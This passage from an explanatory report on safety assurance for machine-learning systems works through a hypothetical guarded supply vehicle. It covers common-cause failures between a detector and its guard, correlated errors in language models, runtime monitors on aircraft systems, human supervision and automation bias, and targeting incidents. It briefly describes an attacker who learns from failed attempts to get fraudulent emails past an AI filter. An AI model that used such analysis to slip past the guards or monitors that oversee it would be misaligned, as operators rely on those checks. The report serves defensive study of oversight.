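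The event tree makes it easy to see that the calculation assumes the guard and detector fail independently. The guard's branch needs the guard's failure rate when the detector has already missed somebody, which may differ from its overall failure rate. If 5 per cent of the detector's misses share a cause with guard failure, such as mud across the front of the vehicle, the guard fails in all 1,000 of those cases and, by chance, in 19 of the other 19,000. The fleet then has 1,019 unguarded misses instead of 20, and about 204 mishaps instead of 4. That is about 0.02 per vehicle, roughly 51 times the figure that assumes independence.

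On the American matrix, where a fatal collision is Catastrophic, the three results fall into three different probability levels:

| Vehicle | Expected mishaps in ten years | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.4 | Frequent | High |
| Guard, independent failures | 0.0004 | Remote | Serious |
| Guard, 5% of misses share a cause | about 0.02 | Probable | High |

In the last row, the guard still prevents about 95 per cent of mishaps, so it is well worth fitting. But it does not change who has to accept the risk. An assessor who assumed independence would have sent the decision to a less senior official.

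A better range sensor would not help much either, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. Even a sensor that never failed by itself would leave 0.02 expected mishaps. To bring the hazard below High, the base would have to show that no more than about 0.15 per cent of detector misses share a cause with guard failure.

### Estimating the shared failures

Engineers call these common-cause failures and often represent them with a beta factor, the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause it shares with another part. The guidance in IEC 61508 derives the factor from a checklist that covers physical separation, maintenance and differences in technology, among other things. For sensors, the factor is between 1 and 10 per cent. Even 1 per cent would give the supply vehicle 0.0044 expected mishaps, which is Occasional, so the risk would still be High.

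The checklist was meant for redundant hardware, typically two similar channels with similar failure rates. The failure rates of the vehicle's two sensors differ tenfold, so the engineers must specify which sensor's failures the percentage refers to. Five per cent of the detector's misses is 5 in a million encounters, while five per cent of the guard's failures is 50 in a million, or half the detector's misses. Using the guard's failures raises expected mishaps to about 0.2.

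Designers usually reduce shared failures by making the safeguards different. A camera needs light and contrast, while a laser scanner supplies its own light, so darkness affects the camera far more. If most of the detector's misses happen on clear nights, the guard may even perform better in those cases than it does on average. When both safeguards are learned, their training data should also differ, because two networks trained on images with hardly any crouching people are likely to miss the same loader. Even different sensors can share a design assumption. In an earlier variant of the example, all the detector's misses were of loaders crouching beside pallets, and a laser that scans a level plane 90 centimetres above the ground would miss them too. That laser could pass every test with standing dummies and still leave expected mishaps at 0.4.

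Two safeguards can fail together more often than chance predicts even if no single event disables both. It is enough that the same conditions make both of them worse. In this example, fog affects 4 per cent of encounters, and within each kind of weather the two sensors fail independently:

| | Detector misses | Guard fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air (96%) | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 250 million |
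| Fog (4%) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25,000 |
| All encounters | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 620,000 |

The averages match the original failure rates, and multiplying them gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 10 million. The true joint rate is about 16 times higher, which gives 0.0064 expected mishaps and a High risk. The correct method is to multiply the failure rates within each condition, then add the results, weighted by how often each condition occurs. This agrees with He and colleagues' definition of residual risk as an expected value over the whole distribution of scenarios. The method corrects only for conditions the engineers thought to separate.

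### Why dependence is hard to measure

Testing the two sensors separately gives almost no information about how much their failures depend on each other. If 5 per cent of misses share a cause, the guard's overall failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.005 in 1,000, a difference too small for any realistic test to detect.

A direct measurement has to count how often the guard fails when the detector misses somebody. The hazard drops below High only if the guard fails on fewer than 1 in 400 of those occasions. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,200 detector misses with no guard failures. One vehicle produces a miss every five years, so collecting the evidence would take about 6,000 vehicle-years.

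The engineers can shorten this by collecting misses from recorded images and re-enacting them in front of the guard. Each re-enactment has to reproduce whatever caused the miss, including any fog or mud, and the collection has to contain each cause in realistic proportion. If the team re-enacts every miss in dry weather, it will remove most of the shared causes it is looking for.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that no feasible method can validate failure independence at the levels critical systems need, for much the same reason that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. They think engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and can detect signs that it is absent. For the supply vehicle, a single joint failure in the first few hundred re-enactments would be enough reason to discard the 0.0004 estimate.

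### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known evidence on independence comes from conventional software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts make a system much more reliable because they wear out separately. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this argument does not automatically apply to software, because software fails from design faults and separate teams may make the same ones.

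In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

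Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, including two cases where eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 joint failures, a tenth as many.

Individual pairs differed greatly from the average. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed together. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on an input where any of the nine Virginia programs failed. A beta factor averaged over all the pairs would have been far too low for the first pair and too high for any pairing of the second Irvine program with a Virginia program.

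Counting shared faults is a poor substitute for counting shared failures, because programs with the same fault can fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. In one pair of programs, this mistake caused 231 failures in the first and 37 in the second, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times.

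The experiment covered one problem, using short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written mostly by inexperienced programmers, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several faults shared with other programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system built from multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but they did not claim that multiple versions are useless. Similarly, the vehicle's guard may be useful even if the guarded vehicle is less reliable than that calculation predicts.

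### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

Extra versions of a program used to be expensive, but *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made them cheap. People have begun to generate many programs from a single specification. The extra versions help less if the models make similar mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that their mistakes are very similar.

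Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither company nor architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

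Some agreement is unsurprising, since a well-written wrong answer can tempt anyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research typically found between human forecasters.

Voting between such models helps less than one would expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but a majority vote cannot identify which one. Part of the shortfall must come from including weak models in the vote. The rest is harder to remove, because the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

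The vehicle's calculation needs the rate at which a second detector misses people whom the first has missed. None of these percentages can replace the 5 per cent used there, because they come from language models answering questions rather than cameras detecting people, and Kim and colleagues measured only how often two models agree when both are wrong. The results still weaken the common argument that a detector from another supplier must be independent. They also suggest that the problem of shared misses may grow as detectors improve, since good detectors will miss only the hard cases.

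For perception systems, Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that a combination of versions is more reliable than its members. They accept that diversity generally helps and object only to putting a number on the benefit. Their example of a case that would probably defeat every version is a 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi. Such a scene is unlikely to have been in any developer's test set.

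### Guards that act while the system runs

In their June 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures, most of which add a guard to the learned component. They divide the system into perception, which builds a map of the surroundings, and action, which uses the map to decide what to do. The architectures differ in which of the two a guard checks and where the guard gets its information.

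A runtime check on actions compares each command with the map before the vehicle carries it out. On the supply vehicle, it could refuse any speed that leaves too little room to brake for a person on the map. Engineers can build and verify such a check without understanding how a learned planner chooses its commands, but they have to know that the map, which comes from the detector, is right. The check causes few extra stops because it reacts to the same objects as the planner. For the same reason, it does not protect anyone the detector has missed, so the 0.4 expected mishaps remain.

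A backup guard with its own sensor, such as the range sensor, avoids that weakness. The engineers need to know only how often the network's misses leave the guard to act and whether the guard tends to fail on the same occasions. But the guard's behaviour is crude. The range sensor cannot distinguish a loader from an empty carton, so it stops hard for both. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the main system then has to plan around the guard and may reject a safe, efficient manoeuvre because it would set off the emergency brake. A guard also may not cover every hazard. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end crashes but none against side-on crashes at junctions.

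False stops cause delays, but they can also cause mishaps, so the calculation should include them. The supply vehicle's guard is needed in a real emergency about once in five years. If it also stops the vehicle needlessly once a month, there will be 60 false stops for every genuine one. If 1 false stop in 10,000 throws the load off a ramp and kills or badly injures somebody, false stops add 0.012 expected mishaps over ten years, 30 times the 0.0004 that remained in the independent case. The engineers could make the guard less sensitive to reduce false stops, but it would then fail more often when somebody is in the way.

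Defence in depth places another layer between the main system and the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby take the idea from nuclear power, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant drifts towards an unsafe state, and a highly assured shutdown system acts last. On the supply vehicle, the middle layer could be a second learned detector that reports any object without classifying it. If it works, the vehicle slows down early and gently, and the range sensor makes fewer abrupt stops. Engineers need only modest confidence in this layer, because the safety claim still rests on the range sensor. If the second detector catches 9 of every 10 people whom the first misses, demands on the range sensor fall from 0.2 a year to 0.02. But the base should not divide the expected mishaps by ten, because the range sensor may miss the same people that both detectors miss.

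The last option is to make the guard's task smaller. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operational design domain into small pieces, called micro-ODDs, each with its own guard. In the loading bay, the supply vehicle could use a short-range sensor and creep. On the open road, it could use a longer-range sensor and slow gradually. Each guard can then have settings that produce fewer false stops than a single compromise would. This requires no more knowledge of the learned detector, but it does require a selector that recognises which situation the vehicle is in, and engineers have to assure that the selector works. The selector is a new common cause of failure, because if it wrongly identified the loading bay as open road, it would switch off the right guard when it is needed.

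### When the guard has to recognise people

The range sensor works because the vehicle may stop for anything solid. If the route leads through a doorway hung with plastic strips, the sensor will detect them as an obstacle and the vehicle will never get through. The base could switch the sensor off at the door, which would leave people there unprotected, or fit a guard that can tell a person from a plastic strip. No one has a precise specification for that task, so the guard would need machine learning too.

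The 1 in 1,000 figure, the firmest number in the calculation, no longer applies when the guard is learned, because it came from a conventional device that engineers could analyse and test. A learned guard's failure rate must be estimated statistically, as the detector's is, with the same doubts about fog, labels and crouching loaders. Its failures are also more likely than a conventional device's to coincide with the detector's. Bloomfield and Rushby call systems with learned guards "unassuredly guarded".

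The software that combines sensor results can also be a shared point of failure. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Several working sensors had detected her, and the radar had registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software that merged their results then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments, and each change prevented it from predicting her path.

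Changing the system's task is often easier than changing its guard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an automated shuttle bus on its own closed track does not need sophisticated perception, and that an aircraft confined to a block of airspace needs only conventional navigation to check its position. The base could move the plastic strips or fence off the route. A fence reduces the number of encounters whether or not two sensors fail together.

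### Two guarded aircraft systems

Aviation researchers have tested guards of both kinds. TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) added a guard based on the network's internal neuron values. They extracted rules that link certain patterns of these values to large errors (more than 1 metre or 5 degrees). When an image triggers a rule, the system discards the estimate and takes another picture. After a set number of failed checks in a row, it aborts.

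The check passed 9,125 of 11,108 test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the outputs into coarse classes. On the images that passed, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 65.8 per cent for position and from 70 to 76 per cent for heading. They then used the error rates in a mathematical model of the aircraft and its controller to calculate the probabilities of leaving the taxiway, which extends 8 metres either side of the centreline, and of turning more than 35 degrees. The guard lowered both probabilities.

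It is a weak guard in the sense used for the supply vehicle. The check passed 2,190 of the 3,333 images that the network had assigned to the wrong heading class, or about two in three. It also discarded 840 images whose heading class was correct, although the position may have been wrong in some. The overall result still improved because most classification errors are harmless, as the controller can correct them with the next image. The limits were also generous compared with Boeing's main requirement, which *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives as staying within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

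Păsăreanu and colleagues also found that the aircraft would very rarely abort, but they assumed that each new picture has an independent 82 per cent chance of passing. Three failures in a row would then occur about 0.6 per cent of the time. If one picture fails because low sun is dazzling the camera, the next two will probably fail as well, and the figure could be closer to 18 per cent. The study calculated its results from recorded images, without moving an aircraft, and assumed that conditions in use would match those images.

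Collins Aerospace has demonstrated guards that don't depend on the neural network's internal values. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer) describes a taxiing system with several different monitors and reports that it stayed safe despite defects in the learned component. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance system built with Boeing. When another aircraft comes too close, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose an escape route. Separate software predicts where both aircraft would go, checks the distance between them and selects the network's plan or the backup. The trials included a moving storm cell and a network that engineers had deliberately made defective.

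The trial with the defective network is the most informative because it forces the guard to act, which ordinary operation would seldom do. A separate mathematical analysis showed that the guard could be needed in practice, because at the minimum separation the collision-avoidance network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft. An assessor could conclude from Cofer's presentation that the switch to the backup works, but the presentation gives no failure rate, such as 1 in 1,000, to enter in a fault tree.

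This guard can work without machine learning because the other aircraft's position comes from ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft broadcast their location, rather than from a picture. If an aircraft broadcasts no position or a wrong one, the network, the backup planner and the check between them could therefore all fail at once.

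## Counting the human operator as a safeguard

The guarded supply vehicle still has about 0.020 expected mishaps in ten years, because some causes, such as mud, disable the detector and the range sensor together. The base could add a remote supervisor who watches the vehicle's video and can stop the vehicle by radio. Engineers assign this person a probability of failing when needed, as they do for any other safeguard in a fault tree.

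If the supervisor catches half of the failures that pass the detector and the guard, the ten-year figure falls from about 0.020 to about 0.0102. This is just inside the Probable level, so the risk is still High. A supervisor who caught slightly more failures would bring the hazard down to Occasional, but a Catastrophic hazard is High at that level too. To reduce the risk to Serious, the supervisor would have to catch more than 95 per cent of the failures.

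### Human reliability analysis

Engineers estimate such probabilities with human reliability analysis. They divide the task into stages and ask how likely the person is to get through each one. The supervisor has to notice somebody on the screen, judge that the vehicle is not going to stop, and press the button in time. If the chances are 70, 90 and 80 per cent, each assuming that the previous stage went well, the supervisor succeeds about half the time:

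0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504

Analysts rarely have data for the exact task, so they start from a standard error rate and adjust it. In SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and published in 2005, the standard rate is 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. Analysts multiply the rate by a factor for each unfavourable condition. For a tired supervisor at the end of a shift, the factors might be 10 for barely enough time, 2 for high stress and 5 for fatigue, which multiply to 100. Simple multiplication would make failure certain, so the method has a correction for three or more unfavourable conditions:

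0.01 × 100 / (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 0.50

This supervisor would misjudge half of the emergencies, not counting any slips in pressing the button. A rested supervisor with time to spare would misjudge 1 in 1,000. So the same person can be a poor safeguard or a very good one, depending on conditions the base controls.

The factors rest largely on expert judgement about nuclear control rooms, where crews have written procedures and often many minutes to act. Several teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform in a nuclear simulator at Halden, Norway, and their estimates for the same task sometimes differed tenfold or more.

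Like the guard, the supervisor may share a cause of failure with the other safeguards. In the earlier fleet of 10,000 vehicles, 1,000 of the 1,019 unguarded misses had a shared cause. If that cause is always mud on the camera, and the supervisor has only that camera's image, the supervisor can catch none of the 1,000 and about half of the other 19, so the ten-year figure stays at 0.020. A second camera on a depot wall would improve safety more than a more attentive supervisor would.

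Adding a second supervisor raises the same difficulty. If each independently misses half of the failures, a quarter get past both. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the same commission gives a formula for people whose errors are highly dependent, for example because they share a room and a screen. Under that formula, the second supervisor misses a failure that the first has missed with probability (1 + 0.5)/2, or 75 per cent. This means 37.5 per cent of failures get past both, and the vehicle has 0.0077 expected mishaps, which is still a High risk.

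### Why supervisors miss failures

Kroll and Berzins report that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. They list several problems, including confusion about modes, dependence on the automation, fatigue from alarms or long watching, and skills that decline without practice. They consider these manageable if designers understand how each arises in a particular system.

Watching is difficult mainly because emergencies are so rare. Both devices fail together about once in 98 vehicle-years, so a supervisor responsible for ten vehicles would face one real emergency in about ten years. In that time, at one false stop per vehicle a month, the supervisor would also see about 1,200 needless stops. The supervisor may come to expect the vehicles to be too cautious, which is the wrong expectation for the one time a vehicle fails to stop when it should. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner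 (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. The supervisor's emergencies are far rarer, at about 1 in 200,000 encounters.

Even a supervisor with perfect judgment can look too late to prevent an accident. Suppose each vehicle has its own screen, and a stop command helps only if the supervisor looks at the right screen within 6 seconds of a person stepping out. A supervisor who checks ten screens in turn, one every 3 seconds, returns to each after 30 seconds and so has a 1 in 5 chance of looking in time. With four vehicles, the chance is 1 in 2. The risk calculation should therefore include the number of vehicles per supervisor. Increasing that number to save wages also increases the expected number of mishaps.

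Mode confusion arises when people do not know what the machine is currently set to do. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (TAID Working Group, 2025) gives an invented example. An operator flies an armed drone that can finish its attack by itself if jamming cuts the radio link. Its software cannot distinguish friendly vehicles from hostile ones, so she has to be certain that the autonomous mode is off while she flies over her own troops. Later she switches it on and confirms a target, but the video cuts out when the drone is still several hundred metres away. From then on she cannot abort the attack or tell whether the drone is still following the vehicle she chose.

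After the link to the drone fails, the operator's probability of correcting an error is zero, however well trained she is. The TAID Working Group therefore wants people to settle the rules of engagement and recovery actions beforehand. It also wants the operator to see an estimate of the drone's chance of success in current conditions, such as dust. The problem is easier to solve for the supply vehicle, which can stop whenever it loses contact with its supervisor.

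### Experiments on deference

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in a 1999 experiment with students in a simplified flight simulator. All the students had gauges that they knew to be fully reliable, and some also had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it 65 per cent of the time.

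The gap between 59 and 97 per cent could change who accepts the supply vehicle's risk. If the base tested its supervisors without the detector and they noticed 97 per cent of people, it might calculate 0.0006 expected mishaps, a Serious risk. If the detector's presence reduced the rate to 59 per cent, the figure would be 0.008 and the risk High. Results from students in a simulator can't provide the exact numbers for a depot, but the comparison shows that the base has to test supervisors with the automation running.

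Experience reduces operators' deference to AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

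Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, gave participants the military task of deciding whether briefly shown figures were enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Deference also depended on the difficulty of the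 task, participants' general trust in AI, and how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

The experiment raises the possibility that a short introductory course could make supervisors more deferential. It does not establish this, because it compared different people at one time and did not train anyone. Its participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, so a base should not copy any of its rates into a fault tree.

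### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them, for example as aircraft or missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The software classified objects using rules that engineers had written, not machine learning.

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a battery near Kuwait's border with Iraq destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. Several safeguards had failed:

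- Classification. The system took the descending Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria covered many such missiles around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- Identification data. Friendly aircraft answer coded radio questions. The battery received no answer to the encrypted question, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. It could not use a simpler, unencrypted mode as a backup because nobody had loaded the codes.
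- Training. The crew had practised against generic threats, not those specific to Iraq, and had not practised recognising false alarms. They had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.
- Command arrangements. The battery was operating by itself without its full communications equipment, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that could have contradicted their screen.

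Because the crew lacked information about the wider situation, they relied more on a classification that their training had taught them to trust. An analyst therefore could not treat these failures as independent.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had identified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. If so, confusion about the mode meant that no human decided to fire.

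The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly, that batteries received too little information from other sensors, and that their operation was largely automatic. This automation suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot units engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified 1 sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms and nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five. The board recommended that operators be more involved and have more control.

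### Failure modes in teams of people and machines

Most of the hazard analyses described earlier treat the operator as an outside user or as another box in a diagram. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes examining each exchange between the operator and the machine while designers can still change the system cheaply.

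Their analysis has five steps. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, each as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They mark every point where information passes between the two, apply a general list of failure modes to each point, and adapt the list to the system. Finally, they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list includes six questions about the machine's output. Applied to a marker that the supply vehicle's detector draws around each person on the supervisor's screen, they might reveal these failures:

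| Property | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | A person has no marker |
| Bias | Do the errors follow a pattern? | Most people without markers are crouching |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | A replayed clip produces a marker only some of the time |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input greatly change the output? | The marker flickers as a loader moves |
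| Uncertainty | Does the output show how sure the system is? | A doubtful shape in fog gets the same marker as a clear one |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually in unfamiliar conditions? | All the markers vanish in the first snow |

A second set of questions concerns whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or stops using it. Larwood and colleagues work through an invented example in which an AI assistant recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If controllers cannot understand a recommendation quickly, they may start ignoring the assistant, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. The same fault can therefore lead to too little reliance or too much, and measures against one may worsen the other. On the supply vehicle, a supervisor might ignore flickering markers or, more dangerously, take a screen without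 markers as proof that the path is clear.

Tracing a failure forward can also reveal a simple remedy. If the display keeps a marker visible for two seconds after the last detection, the supervisor does not see the flicker. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of accepting recommendations. They do not estimate how often any failure occurs, and their only worked example is hypothetical. Analysts therefore still need human reliability analysis or trials to estimate failure rates.

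### The dispute over targeting speed

In military targeting, the person's task is usually to approve what an automated process has prepared. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), at which five witnesses gave evidence on whether existing law and policy are adequate for this. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough for real control. The witnesses came from human rights organisations, policy institutes and a university, and none represented a military command or a supplier of targeting software.

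At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst argued that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than its directive on autonomy in weapons had anticipated. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited new threats, new technology and lessons from the war in Iran, so he was not necessarily proposing tighter limits.

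Much of the debate concerns the missile strike that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. A UN-backed fact-finding mission attributes the strike to the United States and says it killed more than 150 people. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials intend to withhold it until after the midterm elections. Accounts of the inquiry's findings therefore come from unnamed officials.

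The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to help plan strikes in the campaign. As The New Indian Express points out in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, available reporting does not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack the school. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as one. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

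Accounts of the Minab school strike differ on what went wrong between the software and its users. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times) reports that officials interviewed by Bloomberg said some personnel relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that CNN's sources instead described alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that officials ignored for the sake of speed. Both accounts could be true of different stages, but relying too heavily on software and ignoring its alerts would need different remedies. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate the strike and a separate error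 involving AI-generated intelligence. *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (Gulf News) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

The pace of the campaign shows why time matters. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which would have given a single reviewer working without a break less than a minute and a half for each. This is not an estimate of actual review time, because the military had many reviewers and had presumably prepared some targets earlier. But more time alone would not have been enough. A reviewer who checks a target against the database that produced it will confirm an outdated entry, just as the supply vehicle's supervisor sees a clear road through a muddy camera.

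### When people correct the machine

Defenders of human oversight can point to cases where a person prevented a disaster. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar, a separate source, showed nothing. In the Minab case, an independent check would have taken little effort. Semafor reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that an internet search could have prevented the strike.

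Experiments suggest that people add most when they are better than the machine at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. But when people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. Image analysis for targeting may be such a task. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software may have improved, so the comparison needs repeating with the current version.

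Designers can also make people think before they defer. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) delayed the AI's recommendation or required people to decide before seeing it. These participants followed wrong recommendations less often than those who received the recommendation with an explanation, though they liked these designs least. Deciding first protects people only partly, because Holbrook's participants also decided first and the robot still changed their minds.

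The base can measure directly how often its supervisors catch failures, rather than rely on these studies. Airport security services already insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. The base could similarly stage failures with dummies, without warning the supervisors. Five catches in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that they catch more than half of such failures, and 59 in a row that they catch more than 95 per cent. The detector needs 29,956 encounters because the base requires it to be much more reliable than the supervisors.

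The staged failures have to include mud, fog and the last hour of a night shift in realistic proportions, and every supervisor has to take part. Regular tests also expose supervisors to failures more often and keep them alert, so the measured rate applies only while the base continues the tests.

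## Risk estimates for general-purpose models

The detector, the range sensor and the supervisor each have one job, so the base can count how often each has to act and how often it fails. A large language model, which is trained on a vast body of writing to produce text, can do many jobs, such as summarising a work order, translating a safety notice or advising a dispatcher whether to drive on. Engineers call it a general-purpose model, and they cannot give it a single failure rate.

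### What changes when the component is a language model

Suppose the base adds a language model to the dispatcher's computer. Before each shift, the model reads the current work orders and lists the lanes where people will be working on foot, so that the dispatcher can send the supply vehicle another way.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a component is hard to assure. Developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. The missing specification is therefore a bigger problem than for the detector, which at least has a defined task.

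The demands on a general-purpose model are also open-ended. A dispatcher can type anything into a chat window, whereas every image the detector receives either contains a person or does not. People may also change their requests after seeing the answers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of an attacker trying to get fraudulent emails past an AI filter. The attacker learns from the first 100 failures before making the 101st attempt, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the risk.

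A model's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. Lee and colleagues list its instructions, the documents it can look up, the tools it can use and how people work with it. If someone at the base changes the instruction from "list every lane" to "list the main closures", the model may start leaving out small jobs even though its software hasn't changed.

The model's failures are hard to notice. A list that omits lane 4 looks just like a complete one. The model may also report a closure that appears in no work order, which engineers call a hallucination. The dispatcher can catch either error only by reading the work orders, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

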